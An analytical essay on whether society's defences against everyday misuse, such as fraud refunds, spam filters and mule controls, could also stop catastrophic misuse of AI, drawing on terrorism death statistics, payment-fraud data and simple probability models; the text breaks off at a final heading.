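# Whether the defences that contain everyday misuse can prevent catastrophic misuse

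## Everyday misuse, catastrophic misuse and the meaning of resilience

Most deliberate abuse of technology does limited damage, and societies have learned to live with much of it. When a thief buys headphones with a stolen card number, the cardholder has the annoyance of reporting the payment, but the bank refunds it the same week and its fraud staff have one more example to learn from. An attacker who kills several hundred people causes a loss that no institution can reverse, although courts may punish a surviving attacker and governments or insurers may pay the families.

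Societies keep fraud, spam and petty crime at a tolerable level through payment reversal, insurance, reputation systems, the abuse teams of online platforms, background checks and community norms. Does this success give any reason to expect these defences, or others modelled on them, to contain a rare attack that kills hundreds of people or more? The question matters for policy on artificial intelligence (AI) because companies now sell access to general-purpose AI systems and some developers publish their models for anyone to download. Some writers expect society to absorb misuse of these systems much as it absorbs fraud, while others reply that it absorbs fraud only because each fraud is small.

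### Three scales of misuse

Nuisance-level misuse is frequent, deliberate abuse, such as spam and card fraud, that typically does small and mostly recoverable harm in each instance. The total harm can still be very large, and some victims lose their life savings.

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a technology in a way that kills very many people or does damage from which recovery is slow or impossible. An attack that disabled a country's power grid for months could qualify even if few people died on the first day. A mass-casualty attack is one intended to kill many people at once, which includes mass shootings and larger attacks. Most mass-casualty attacks fall short of a catastrophe.

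"Very many" is vague, and legislators have had to pick a number. California's Senate Bill 53, a law of September 2025, requires large developers of the most computationally demanding AI models ("frontier models") to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escaping the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft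 if a human did it.

California's threshold of fifty casualties is low compared with some others in the literature. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reserves "civilizational devastation" for events at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is more than a billion people, over twenty million times California's figure. A defence that works well against harms near the bottom of that range may be worthless against those near the top, and nearly all the available evidence is about harms near the bottom.

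Most mass shootings fall below even California's threshold. A gunman who had taken only ordinary advice from a chatbot would also fall outside the definition however many people he shot, because the model would have done none of the three things the statute lists. Mass shootings are still useful evidence, because the toll of an attack depends on the attacker's aims and means, and mass shooters wanted many deaths and acted on that wish. Many did not expect to survive, which puts them much closer than any card thief to what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

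Someone able to build a weapon that kills thousands, though, is probably more patient and better at concealment than the average gunman. A defence that misses clumsy attackers will probably miss careful ones too, but even one that catches the clumsy ones may let careful ones through.

### Resilience and adaptation

The everyday defences all leave the technology in general use and aim to reduce the harm it causes. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sets out this approach systematically. It traces the harm from an AI system through five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads to users, somebody uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to a wider impact.

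Capability-modifying measures, in the paper's terms, act on development or diffusion. A developer might train a model to refuse certain requests, release it in stages, or cut off customers who break the terms of service. Adaptation covers everything later in the chain. It takes as given which capabilities exist and who has them, and reduces the damage that results. The paper compares the pair to the two halves of climate policy, cutting emissions and preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

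Adaptation in turn takes three forms, depending on the step at which it acts. The running example is spear phishing, a fraudulent message tailored to one recipient, which a criminal writes with AI to reach a company's confidential files. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The company keeps its employees' contact details out of public view, and the state threatens punishment. Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, through staff training, warnings on suspicious emails and tight limits on who can open sensitive files. Remedy limits the consequences of a successful theft. The company might have planted false documents among the real ones beforehand, so that a buyer cannot trust the stolen files. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a shorter essay for general readers, uses a phisher who is after money, with a better spam filter as the defence and insurance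 or compensation as the remedy.

Bernardi and colleagues give several reasons why capability-modifying measures are not enough on their own. One is that training costs fall over time. Computing for OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As more actors can afford to build a given capability, overseeing all of them becomes impractical and, the paper argues, undesirable. Small teams with a copy of a model can also cheaply remove its safeguards. Finally, restrictions affect legitimate users too, since a model that refuses questions about viruses is less useful to a virology student.

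These are good reasons to want adaptation, but they are not evidence that it will be enough in the worst cases. The paper offers its examples as aids to brainstorming and makes no claim about the merits of particular measures. The meaning of "remedy" also varies greatly between those examples. For a phishing victim, it can mean getting the money back. For a terrorist cyberattack on critical infrastructure, it includes compensation schemes, backup power for hospitals and rehearsed plans for restarting the grid. Backup power may prevent further deaths, and compensation spreads the cost, but neither reverses the deaths that have already happened.

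Online platforms routinely ban abusive customers, but when an AI developer does so, Bernardi and colleagues classify the ban as a limit on diffusion. Much of what developers do about misuse is therefore an everyday defence that also restricts access, so the dispute is not a simple choice between resilience and restriction.

Resilience, in their usage, is a society's capacity to keep adapting. This means repeatedly identifying and assessing risks, finding and assessing possible responses, then carrying them out and measuring whether they work. Societies do this slowly. Decades passed between wide understanding of the harm from smoking and effective measures against it. Some risks don't allow time for several rounds, and the authors warn that some may threaten permanent damage if a pathway to harm "proceeds unchecked, even temporarily". Their account allows society to adapt before harm occurs,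 but doing so depends on forecasts, whereas a bank's fraud team can work from last week's cases.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, defines resilience more broadly. A resilient society can resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it, and adapt so that the next one does less damage. Against a biological attack, resisting could mean that companies which make DNA to order check each order for dangerous sequences. Contact tracing and quarantine would help to absorb the attack, stockpiled vaccines and antibiotics would speed recovery, and stronger international rules would be a form of adaptation. This definition, which is distinct from limiting who has a technology, is more useful for comparing defences because it includes measures that stop an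 attack as well as those that repair the damage.

Bengio and colleagues judge current efforts to build resilience to AI "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage. For most measures they found little concrete evidence of effectiveness in an AI context, and their own examples draw on precedents that did not involve AI. The UK AI Security Institute has awarded seed grants of up to £4 million in total for safeguarding societal systems, while private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024 alone. A $25 billion pledge by the OpenAI Foundation could narrow this gap, but AI resilience is one of several causes it covers. The untested measures may still work, but anyone confident in them is relying mostly on analogy with older problems, and the two camps dispute how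 good that analogy is.

### The argument and the reply

The sceptical argument runs as follows.

1. Everyday defences keep nuisance-level misuse in check by relying on certain features of it: each loss is small, similar attempts recur often enough for defenders to learn from them, and most losses are recoverable.
2. Catastrophic misuse lacks these features. One success is already intolerable, successes are too rare to learn from, and the damage is slow or impossible to repair.
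3. A defence's record under conditions on which it relies is weak evidence of how it will perform without them.
4. So success against nuisance-level misuse says little about success against catastrophic misuse.

The argument concludes only that the defences' record against everyday misuse is a poor guide to how they would handle catastrophic misuse, not that they will fail. It depends mostly on whether a defence relies on losses being small or recoverable. A refund works only if the loss is recoverable. An identity check at the point of sale may have developed amid thousands of petty frauds without depending on the losses being small. The argument therefore has to be assessed separately for each defence.

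Bostrom and the security technologist Bruce Schneier both make versions of this argument. Schneier (2013), in *Our Security Models Will Never Work*, observes that most security acts after the fact. Societies let people own baseball bats and arrest those who use them in a riot, which works only while society can tolerate the riots. When it cannot, governments turn to surveillance and prohibition, which hold back amateurs better than professionals. As technology gives individuals more destructive power, and more people have that power, Schneier expects that someone will eventually get past the defences. He still calls resilience "the best answer we have right now", though he doubts that it does more than gain time. He also thinks societies can survive more than they suppose, as the United States survived the ruin of New Orleans by Hurricane Katrina. This complicates the premise about recovery,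 because a country can recover from a loss that is final for its victims.

Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion by considering policing. No state can make it virtually impossible for an individual to commit an act that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose, and for ordinary crimes no state needs to. But if a nuclear bomb had required only glass, metal and a battery, as he imagines, the same imperfect policing would have led to the loss of many cities. He adds that the more destructive a single incident would be, the harder it can be to carry out and still put a society in danger. He leaves open whether any such technology remains to be discovered. The economist Robin Hanson, replying in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* on his blog Overcoming Bias, doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, and notes that he has yet to see a data series that shows such a trend. He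 questions the argument's urgency rather than its logic, since without the trend existing defences face no harder test than they already do.

The opposing view is that defences against everyday misuse can also prevent catastrophic misuse, because attackers can be caught while they prepare. People who plan a massacre need money, accounts, materials and a place to work, and some need helpers, so they deal with the same institutions as thieves. The bank that watches for stolen cards also sees odd purchases of chemicals, and the abuse team that hunts for scam accounts may come across a user who is researching a weapon. Some attackers commit lesser offences first, or tell somebody what they intend. A plot with many steps gives defenders many chances to stop it, and they need only one. Frequent petty cases also justify the cost of staff, train them and keep the data current, whereas a unit that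 dealt only with catastrophes would have almost nothing to practise on. If all this is right, defenders become competent because everyday abuse is small and frequent, and they can use that competence against a serious attacker. It also matters less that the final harm is irreversible, because the defenders intervene before it happens. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who favour resilience over restrictions on who may have advanced AI, come closest to holding this view.

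The decline in road deaths offers it some support. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* notes that these deaths began to fall around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept rising, thanks to seat belts, crumple zones, enforced speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving. Deaths cannot be undone, so a society can evidently adapt to irreversible harm. But each crash did limited damage, engineers and lawmakers had many to study, and drivers were not trying to cause crashes that seat belts could not protect against. The essay also cautions that the speed of AI's spread and the range of its uses make adaptation harder.

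### Stop rate, base rate and false positives

Whether everyday institutions would catch a serious attacker is partly a question of how often their defences fail. The stop rate of a defence is the share of attempts it blocks, and the rest are its misses. People accept a spam filter that misses a few messages because deleting them takes a moment. They would not accept the same stop rate against attacks that each kill hundreds of people.

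The base rate is the proportion of real attackers among the people a defender screens. A customs officer on a busy smuggling route will often be right to suspect a suitcase, but if the same officer screened a school party with the same skill, nearly every suspicion would be wrong. Card fraud is common enough for a bank's suspicions to be worth acting on, whereas people planning a mass killing are extremely rare among the customers of any bank, gun shop or AI company.

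A false positive is a harmless person or act that a screen flags as dangerous. Defenders can usually raise the stop rate by being more suspicious, but this produces more false positives. A bank that wrongly blocks a traveller's card can fix the mistake with a text message. When police wrongly treat someone as a would-be mass murderer, the harm to that person is much greater, and an apology does not undo it.

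## How many misses a defence can afford

The stop rate a society needs depends on what each miss costs. For frequent harm, the useful figure is the expected loss:

expected loss = attempts × miss rate × loss per miss

Suppose criminals attempt a million frauds of $100 each in a year, and the banks stop 90 per cent of them. The other 100,000 succeed and cost $10 million, which a payment system can absorb by adding a little to the price of each transaction. If each fraud succeeds or fails independently of the others, the banks can also predict next year's loss to within about 1 per cent, because the number of successes will almost always be within 1,000 of 100,000.

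Now suppose, again for illustration, that a defence with the same stop rate faces 20 attempts at a mass-casualty attack. The formula gives two expected successes, which is correct but of little use to a government that cannot tolerate even one. It needs to know the chance that any attempt succeeds. Write q for the miss rate and n for the number of attempts. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − q, and all of them fail with probability (1 − q)^n, so

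chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If a defence stops 90 per cent of attempts (q = 0.1), the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts (n = 20) gets through is 88 per cent. That chance falls to 18 per cent if the defence stops 99 per cent of attempts, and to about 2 per cent if it stops 99.9 per cent.

The same formula shows how much rarity helps the defender. At a stop rate of 99.9 per cent, a million attempts would make at least one success practically certain, while 20 attempts leave that 2 per cent chance. When the chance is this small, it is roughly n times q, so halving the number of attempts does as much good as halving the miss rate. Catastrophic harm can therefore be prevented without a perfect defence, but only if the defence can reach a very high stop rate against attackers it has seldom seen, without the constant practice that banks get. If some technology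 made such attacks easier to try, and 200 people tried instead of 20, the chance of at least one success would rise from 2 to 18 per cent with no change in the defence.

### When one method works for every attacker

The second formula assumes that attempts are independent, so one attacker's success doesn't change the next one's chances. This assumption fails when attackers learn from each other. Suppose a defence stops 99.9 per cent of attempts until one succeeds, after which the method spreads and every later attempt succeeds. The chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is still 2 per cent. But if any attempt succeeds, ten or eleven will on average, whereas independent attempts would nearly always have produced only one success.

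Shared weaknesses can also exist from the start. If the 90 per cent stop rate reflects a one-in-ten chance that the defence has a gap known to all 20 attackers, the chance of any success falls from 88 per cent to 10 per cent. But if the gap exists, all 20 get through. The expected number of successes is two either way.

An average stop rate can also mislead because attackers differ in skill. If a defence always stops 18 clumsy attackers but stops each of two careful ones only half the time, its overall stop rate is 95 per cent. Putting that average into the formula gives a 64 per cent chance of at least one attack succeeding, but the true figure is 75 per cent.

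Real attackers do copy each other, though not always well. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, describe the attempt on the London Underground of 21 July 2005 as a direct imitation of the bombings two weeks earlier. The main charges in all four bombs failed to explode. The imitators knew the method had worked but apparently lacked the skill to repeat it. Instructions good enough to replace that skill would make attempts much less independent of each other.

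### How deadly terrorist attacks are

Both calculations treat every success as equally bad. Losses from terrorist attacks are heavy-tailed, meaning a few extreme events make up a large part of the total.

Clauset and colleagues measured this with a database from the National Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism (MIPT), which by June 2006 held more than 28,000 attacks worldwide since 1968. Each record covers one target in one place on one day, so the attacks of 11 September 2001 appear as three events. Of the attacks in the database, 9,101 killed at least one person. Those attacks killed 4.35 people on average, and the deadliest, in New York, killed 2,749.

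They fitted a power law, in which the frequency of attacks that kill x people is proportional to x^−α above some minimum size. The exponent α sets how quickly large attacks become rare. They chose the α that made the recorded deaths most probable, and set the minimum where the fitted curve lay closest to the data. This gave an exponent of 2.38, with a standard error of 0.06, for attacks that killed 12 people or more. Under this curve, attacks that kill at least ten times as many people are about one twenty-fourth as common. This decline is slow compared with that of everyday quantities such as height. They calculated that if Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, one American would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

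The paper also offers a simple model of how such a pattern might arise. Suppose an attack's potential death toll grows exponentially with the time spent planning it, while the chance that the plot survives arrest, accident or loss of nerve shrinks exponentially. Few long plots survive, but those that do are so much deadlier that the two effects together produce a power law. If attackers and states are evenly matched, the exponent is near 2, not far from the measured one. The paper calls this a toy model and admits that several of its assumptions are unrealistic. Still, it shows how a heavy tail could remain even if long planning gave defenders many chances to intervene and they stopped nearly all ambitious plots.

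### The chance of an attack like that of September 2001

Six years later Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked how surprising the New York attack was, given all the others. They used 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 and removed the New York attack so it could not influence the answer. The deadliest remaining attack was a bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, that killed about 500 people. They then drew 10,000 resamples of the data, fitted a curve to the deadliest attacks in each, and calculated the chance that at least one attack would kill at least 2,749 people.

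A simplified version of their calculation uses the formula for at least one success, where q is now the chance that a deadly attack reaches that size. The fitted power law has an exponent of 2.4 above ten deaths, so q is about 1 in 35,000. Over 13,274 attacks, this gives a 32 per cent chance of at least one. The full procedure gave 11 to 35 per cent, depending on the shape of the curve. Clauset and Woodard concluded that the attack was not a statistical outlier. A second database, with a broader definition of terrorism, gave 53 per cent, but with a 90 per cent interval from 12 to 85 per cent.

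*The Annals of Applied Statistics* printed six comments beside the paper, all titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. The most damaging came from Reich and Porter (2013), who fitted a more flexible curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, and varied the number of deaths at which the "tail" begins. Their estimate fell sharply as they raised that cut-off. In the table, the generalised Pareto rows are theirs and the rest are Clauset and Woodard's. The tails of the log-normal and stretched exponential curves eventually thin out faster than a power law's.

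| Curve fitted to the tail | Tail begins at (deaths) | Chance of at least one attack of 2,749 deaths, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 10 | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law | estimated anew in each resample | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 10 | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 10 | 11% | 6–17% |
| Generalised Pareto | 10 | 9% | 3–18% |
| Generalised Pareto | 50 | 1% | 0–7% |
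| Generalised Pareto | 100 | near 0% | 0–0.2% |

Reich and Porter defend the higher cut-off with an analogy to weather. In the southern United States, thunderstorms bring most of the rain but tropical storms bring the most extreme rainfall, and thunderstorm data are a dubious guide to tropical storms. They similarly question whether the 853 attacks with more than ten deaths are comparable to the September 2001 attacks. Their own estimate also has a weakness, since only 33 attacks killed more than 100 people, and they concede that the power law's results depend much less on the cut-off than theirs do.

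Mohler (2013) found a similar problem among attacks with explosives, where the power law fits the 40 to 50 deadliest badly. Fitting a separate slope to those attacks cut the estimated chance of a bombing as deadly as the September 11 attacks from 37 per cent to about 4 per cent. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the procedure on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. In two of six set-ups, intervals that should have contained that answer 90 per cent of the time did so only 64 and 71 per cent of the time. Schoenberg (2013) suggested that a curve seismologists use for earthquakes, which has a thinner tail, might make September 11 an outlier after all.

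Several of the critics also doubted that attacks are independent draws from one unchanging process. Mohler notes that attacks cluster over weeks and months, and Gill (2013) notes that terrorism in Western Europe fell sharply as groups such as the Provisional IRA disappeared. Clauset and Woodard accept that the assumption cannot be strictly true, but think it reasonable for the whole world over decades. In their rejoinder they argue that flexible curves risk overfitting when the tail contains so few attacks, and that only the power law has a published mechanism behind it. They concede that statistics offers no clear way to choose between the curves. Some later work takes the power law as given, so it does not help with that choice. *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026), for example, fits exponents to both wars but explicitly does not assess how good the fits are.

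The disagreement is about whether a defender can learn anything about huge attacks from small ones. If one process produces both, then reducing ordinary terrorism also reduces the chance of a disaster. Clauset and Woodard's forecasts for 2012 to 2021 assume this. With about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, they put the chance of another attack on the scale of September 11 at 19 to 46 per cent, and with 400 a year at 4 to 12 per cent. No such attack came in that decade, which was the likelier outcome under either forecast. On Reich and Porter's view, smaller attacks reveal little about the largest, and a police force could become very good at stopping small attacks without learning how to stop the largest. Even if one process does produce both, the evidence covers only political killings, from one death to 2,749, and doesn't show that the pattern extends to card fraud.

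The data are also thinnest for the weapons that most worry writers on AI. In the 2007 study, only 19 of the 10,878 attacks that killed or injured anyone used chemical or biological agents. These databases cannot be used to calculate the miss rate for any weapon, because they mainly record attacks that took place. Gill points out that attackers cancel plots and that governments sometimes have reasons not to report the ones they foil. Clauset and Woodard therefore describe their probabilities as conditional on whatever prevention was already in place.

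### Why average losses are a poor guide to budgets

A bank can plan its fraud budget from last year's losses. The same method fails with heavy-tailed losses, even when the records are accurate. Suppose an attack killing 3,000 people has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year. The long-run average is 30 deaths a year. Yet a planner who looks back over 20 years will find no such attack 82 per cent of the time, and will then budget as if the average were zero. Otherwise, the planner will find at least one attack and calculate an average of 150 or more deaths a year, at least five times the true average.

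The fitted curve for terrorism has the same property. With an exponent of 2.38, the deadliest tenth of the attacks in the tail account for just over half of the deaths there, and the deadliest hundredth for more than a quarter, so an average taken before one of those attacks is well below the true average. For armed conflicts, Taleb and Cirillo estimate in a chapter of *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) that the true average death toll is at least three times the recorded average.

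More elaborate models can make the same mistake. Clauset and colleagues took a regression model that used features of a country, such as its political institutions and income, to predict how many attacks it would suffer, and refitted it to predict deaths per attack. Its highest prediction was under ten deaths, but the deadliest attack killed 2,749 people.

Even a correct average would be the wrong basis for some decisions. A health service that plans for 30 deaths a year could not treat the casualties of an attack that kills 3,000 in a morning. The risk also looks small over any period in which officials make decisions. White (2013) notes that a probability of 11 to 35 per cent over 40 years is roughly 1 in 100,000 on a given day. On the 30 per cent estimate, the chance of such an attack somewhere in the world during a minister's four-year term is about 3.5 per cent, so a minister who cut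 the budget for preventing one would probably leave office before one happened.

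## Reversing the loss in payment fraud and spam

Losses to payment fraud are frequent, but most are small and refundable. In 2025 British banks recorded 3.81 million cases in which criminals used a card or account without its holder's consent. The losses came to £703.4 million, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade association. The average loss on a card was £158, and banks refunded almost every case.

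Yet the same banks stopped only 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal this way. Customers accept this rate, which would be hopeless against mass-casualty attacks, because they get refunds. But refunds do less than they seem to, as following the money from a single stolen password shows.

### From a stolen password to cash

*Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, by the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley, examines what happens when a thief has the password to an American's bank account. The thief can log in and send money elsewhere, but once the customer notices, she tells the bank that she did not make the transfer. Regulation E, the Federal Reserve's rule on electronic transfers, then limits her loss to $50 if she reports it within two days of discovering it. *Phishing and Money Mules*, by the same researchers, points out that even a customer who wrote her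 PIN on her debit card keeps this protection. Most banks also waive the $50.

A dishonest customer could abuse this guarantee by sending her savings to another account that she secretly controls, denying the transfer and collecting the same sum from the bank. Banks offer the guarantee and still stay in business, so Florêncio and Herley infer that banks rarely allow a transfer that is both easy to deny and impossible to reverse. Anyone can deny a payment that needs only a password, so the bank keeps such payments reversible. Nobody can reverse a Western Union transfer or a cashier's cheque, so the customer has to appear in person, show identification and sign.

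A stolen password therefore gives the thief access only to money that the bank can take back. Opening an account under a false name would help, but US banks ask new customers for government identification and a Social Security number, usually at a branch with cameras, and they quickly freeze accounts that receive stolen money. Most thieves instead use a money mule, a person who passes the money on through their own account. Many mules think they are working from home as an "account manager" for a foreign firm. The thief uses the stolen password to pay the mule, who keeps a commission and wires the rest abroad. The bank can reverse the payment to the mule but not the wire, because the mule authorised it.

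Florêncio and Herley give the example of a $9,000 theft in which the mule keeps 10 per cent.

| | Before the victim notices | After the refund and reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Bank | $0 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The reversal takes $9,000 from the mule, who has only $900 of it left. The thief keeps the other $8,100, so in effect he has stolen it from the mule. Mules tend to be poor, and when one can't pay, the bank takes the loss. Florêncio and Herley guess, from the recovery rate for fraudulent cheques, that banks get back about 30 per cent of what mules owe.

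### Undoing, compensating and removing the gain

People would say the bank in this example "recovered" the customer's money, but that word can mean three different things. The first is undoing the harm, which the bank could have done by freezing the $9,000 before the mule withdrew it. The second is compensating the victim, which shifts the loss to somebody else, in this case the mule or the bank. The third is taking away the thief's gain. In this example the victim gets full compensation and the thief keeps all his gain.

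The victim has little reason to care which of these happened, because any dollar can replace the one lost. Payment fraud is unusual in this respect, which is easy to forget when comparing it with other harms.

A bank that acts fast enough can reverse both the victim's loss and the criminal's gain. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes an elderly home buyer in Missouri who received a fraudulent email about a property purchase and wired more than $1.3 million to the wrong account. The FBI asked the banks to freeze that account. Its owner was found to be the victim of another scam and had been told to send $1 million to Hong Kong. A month later, a city government office in Oregon wired over $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank queried the payment, and the sending bank recalled it.

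In 2025 the FBI's recovery team took up 3,900 incidents in which thieves had tried to take a total of $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million (58 per cent) of it. In these cases banks might still have been able to reach the money, so the rate for fraud in general must be much lower. The frozen sum is about 3 per cent of the $20.9 billion in losses reported to the FBI that year.

### Why stolen passwords are cheap

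Criminals would ask far more for stolen bank credentials if the accounts were easy to empty. Florêncio and Herley report that sellers ask for at most about 5 per cent of the money in the accounts. In one case, the asking price for access to $10 million was $500. The security company Symantec found sellers asking $163 million for accounts that it valued at $5.3 billion, about 3 per cent.

Their explanation is that there are far fewer mules than stolen passwords. Torpig, a network of infected computers, collected 8,310 bank passwords in ten days, or about 300,000 a year. A typical mule handles a single transfer of just under $10,000, so using all those passwords would take about 300,000 mules a year. Cisco, the network equipment company, estimated that stolen credentials might outnumber available mules by as many as 10,000 to one. Thieves therefore sell the passwords they can't use for very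 little.

The prices are weak evidence by themselves. They are asking prices, and Florêncio and Herley know of no published account of anyone observing a completed sale. Sellers on these markets also often cheat, which would lower prices even if accounts were easy to empty, an explanation they had offered in an earlier paper. Their stronger argument is that banks could not afford to guarantee refunds if thieves could easily make irreversible transfers.

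If the supply of money mules limits theft, making passwords harder to steal might not reduce theft until passwords became scarcer than mules. Closing mule accounts would reduce it directly. British banks disrupted 12,438 mules in 2025, according to UK Finance.

### Businesses without the guarantee

Florêncio and Herley limit their conclusions to the bank accounts of US consumers. Regulation E does not cover businesses, and thieves often target small businesses, which have more money than households and weaker controls than large companies. The paper lists five thefts from businesses and a charity in which banks reversed a large part of the loss. The thieves took about $5.0 million in total, of which banks blocked or reversed about $4.0 million.

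The journalist Brian Krebs, whose reporting supplied those five cases, objected that small and mid-size firms are the main victims of this crime and are liable for what the bank can't recover. The security blogger jabenninghoff, in *On Money Mules and Credential Theft*, largely agrees, and adds that the paper is misleading because it cites transfers that banks reversed and omits those they couldn't. Even in the paper's favourable cases, about a fifth of the money was lost.

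The two sides also disagree about why banks give refunds. Florêncio and Herley think guarantees are good for business, and that banks might offer them even without Regulation E. jabenninghoff replies that once the law caps a consumer's loss at $50, waiving the last $50 costs the bank almost nothing, and that banks willingly pass losses to business customers, whom the law does not protect. Banks' treatment of small firms supports jabenninghoff. The payment system determines whether a payment can be reversed, but victims seem to be fully compensated only when a law makes somebody pay.

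### Payments that the victim authorised

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks the victim into sending the money herself, perhaps for a nonexistent car or a sham investment fund, so she cannot truthfully deny making the payment. Warnings help less against this kind of fraud. A bank can check whether the name on an account matches the name the customer typed, but the check does not help if she trusts the fraudster and typed his correct name.

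British victims lost £576.4 million to APP fraud in 2025, 19 per cent more than in 2024, and got back £354.3 million, or 61 per cent. UK Finance's figures for three kinds of scam show how the share returned varies with the size of the loss.

| Scam | Cases in 2025 | Average loss per case | Share of losses returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (goods that never arrive) | 175,809 | £671 | 78% |
| Romance | 6,335 | about £6,200 | 67% |
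| Investment | 14,893 | about £14,900 | 48% |

Victims of the largest frauds recovered the smallest share. Size may not be the only reason. Investment scams can run for years before the victim notices, and many of those counted in 2025 probably began before the current refund rule.

That rule is the UK's reimbursement requirement, which the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) brought in on 7 October 2024. Seers reported for Reuters in 2026 that no other country compels banks to refund victims of this kind of fraud. Payment firms must refund individuals, very small businesses and small charities up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. The victim must claim within 13 months, and the firm may deduct up to £100. It can refuse to refund a customer who ignored warnings or was otherwise seriously careless. The rule does not cover card payments, transfers abroad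 or payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

PSR (2026) reports that over the first 18 months firms returned £316 million, or 88 per cent of the money lost in claims covered by the rule. They rejected only 3 per cent of claims for lack of caution, and the regulator sees no sign that the prospect of a refund has made customers noticeably more careless.

The fraud itself also fell. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the regulator, compared scams by the date they happened. In the rule's first year, their monthly value over Faster Payments, the UK's main system for instant transfers, was about 21 per cent below the 2023 average. The fall is equivalent to £73 million a year, while the extra costs to payment firms were £44 million to £56 million. The share of losses that firms refunded, including losses from scams outside the rule, rose from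 54 to 65 per cent.

Frontier Economics attributes at least part of the fall to the new incentives. Before the rule, firms that received stolen money had little financial reason to look for money mules among their customers, but now they owe half of each refund. The largest falls came at firms that had the most fraud beforehand. However, the rule applied to every firm at once, so the evaluation had no comparison group, and it could not count long-running scams that victims had not yet discovered. Some criminals may have moved to payments the rule did not cover.

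UK Finance (2026) disputes this success, citing its own figure of a 19 per cent rise. The two figures measure different things, because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, which may be long after the payment, and includes business and international payments. Its members pay the refunds, so it has an interest in arguing that technology and telecoms companies should share the cost. But it is right that a refund made after the money has gone leaves the criminal with the proceeds and does not remove the victim's distress.

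The British rule shows how compensation can lead to prevention, because it places the cost on a firm that can do something about the crime. The regulator originally planned a cap of £415,000 but, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, lowered it to £85,000 after parts of the banking industry raised concerns. The lower cap affects few victims, since more than 99 per cent of reimbursable claims fall under it. But it limits this approach to prevention, because even in a scheme designed to protect victims, firms have no duty to cover the part of a large loss above the cap.

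### Cryptocurrency and ransomware

No bank can cancel a cryptocurrency transfer when the sender complains. People reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, of which $11.4 billion involved cryptocurrency. The largest part of the cryptocurrency losses, $7.2 billion, came from fake investment schemes. Their operators typically show victims invented profits to encourage larger payments, then disappear when the victims try to withdraw.

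The FBI has no way to reverse the payments, so it tries to warn victims before they send more. Through Operation Level Up, it notified 3,780 victims in 2025, 78 per cent of whom did not know they were being cheated. The FBI estimates that these warnings saved them $226 million, roughly 3 per cent of the year's reported losses from such schemes. It also referred 38 victims to a specialist for suicide intervention. Fraud of this kind is common enough to count as nuisance-level misuse, but a refund could not undo some of its harm.

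Ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays, differs because the victim can prepare in advance to reverse the harm. The FBI advises companies to keep encrypted, unalterable backups of all their data offline or off-site. A company with such backups can restore its files and refuse to pay, which undoes much of the harm. Otherwise, it may depend on the criminal for the key to unlock its data.

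Backups can't restore the working days lost during recovery, and they don't help if the attacker has also copied confidential files and threatens to publish them. Official loss figures leave out much of this damage. The FBI received 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025, with reported losses of only $32.3 million. It warns that this total normally excludes lost business, time, wages, files and equipment, and that some victims report no loss figure at all. Healthcare was among the sectors hit hardest by the most common types of ransomware. Even if a hospital restores its records from a backup, its doctors will have spent hours unable to read them.

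### Spam, where a miss costs seconds

Spam needs no refund because a typical missed message does too little harm to be worth repairing. Suppose someone receives 100 spam messages a day and takes five seconds to delete each one that gets past the filter. If the filter stops 99 per cent, deleting the rest takes about half an hour a year. If it stops only 90 per cent, deleting them takes about five hours, which is irritating but bearable. Email remains useful without anyone having to identify the senders or recover anything.

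The acceptable miss rate depends on what the message does. Fraudsters also use email for business email compromise, in which they pose as a supplier or colleague and persuade staff to send a payment to the wrong account. The FBI received 24,768 complaints of this in 2025, with an average loss of about $123,000. An office that accepts one missed advertisement in a hundred could not accept the same miss rate for these messages, so it has to add other checks, such as telephoning the supplier before changing its bank details.

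### Attackers who do not want money

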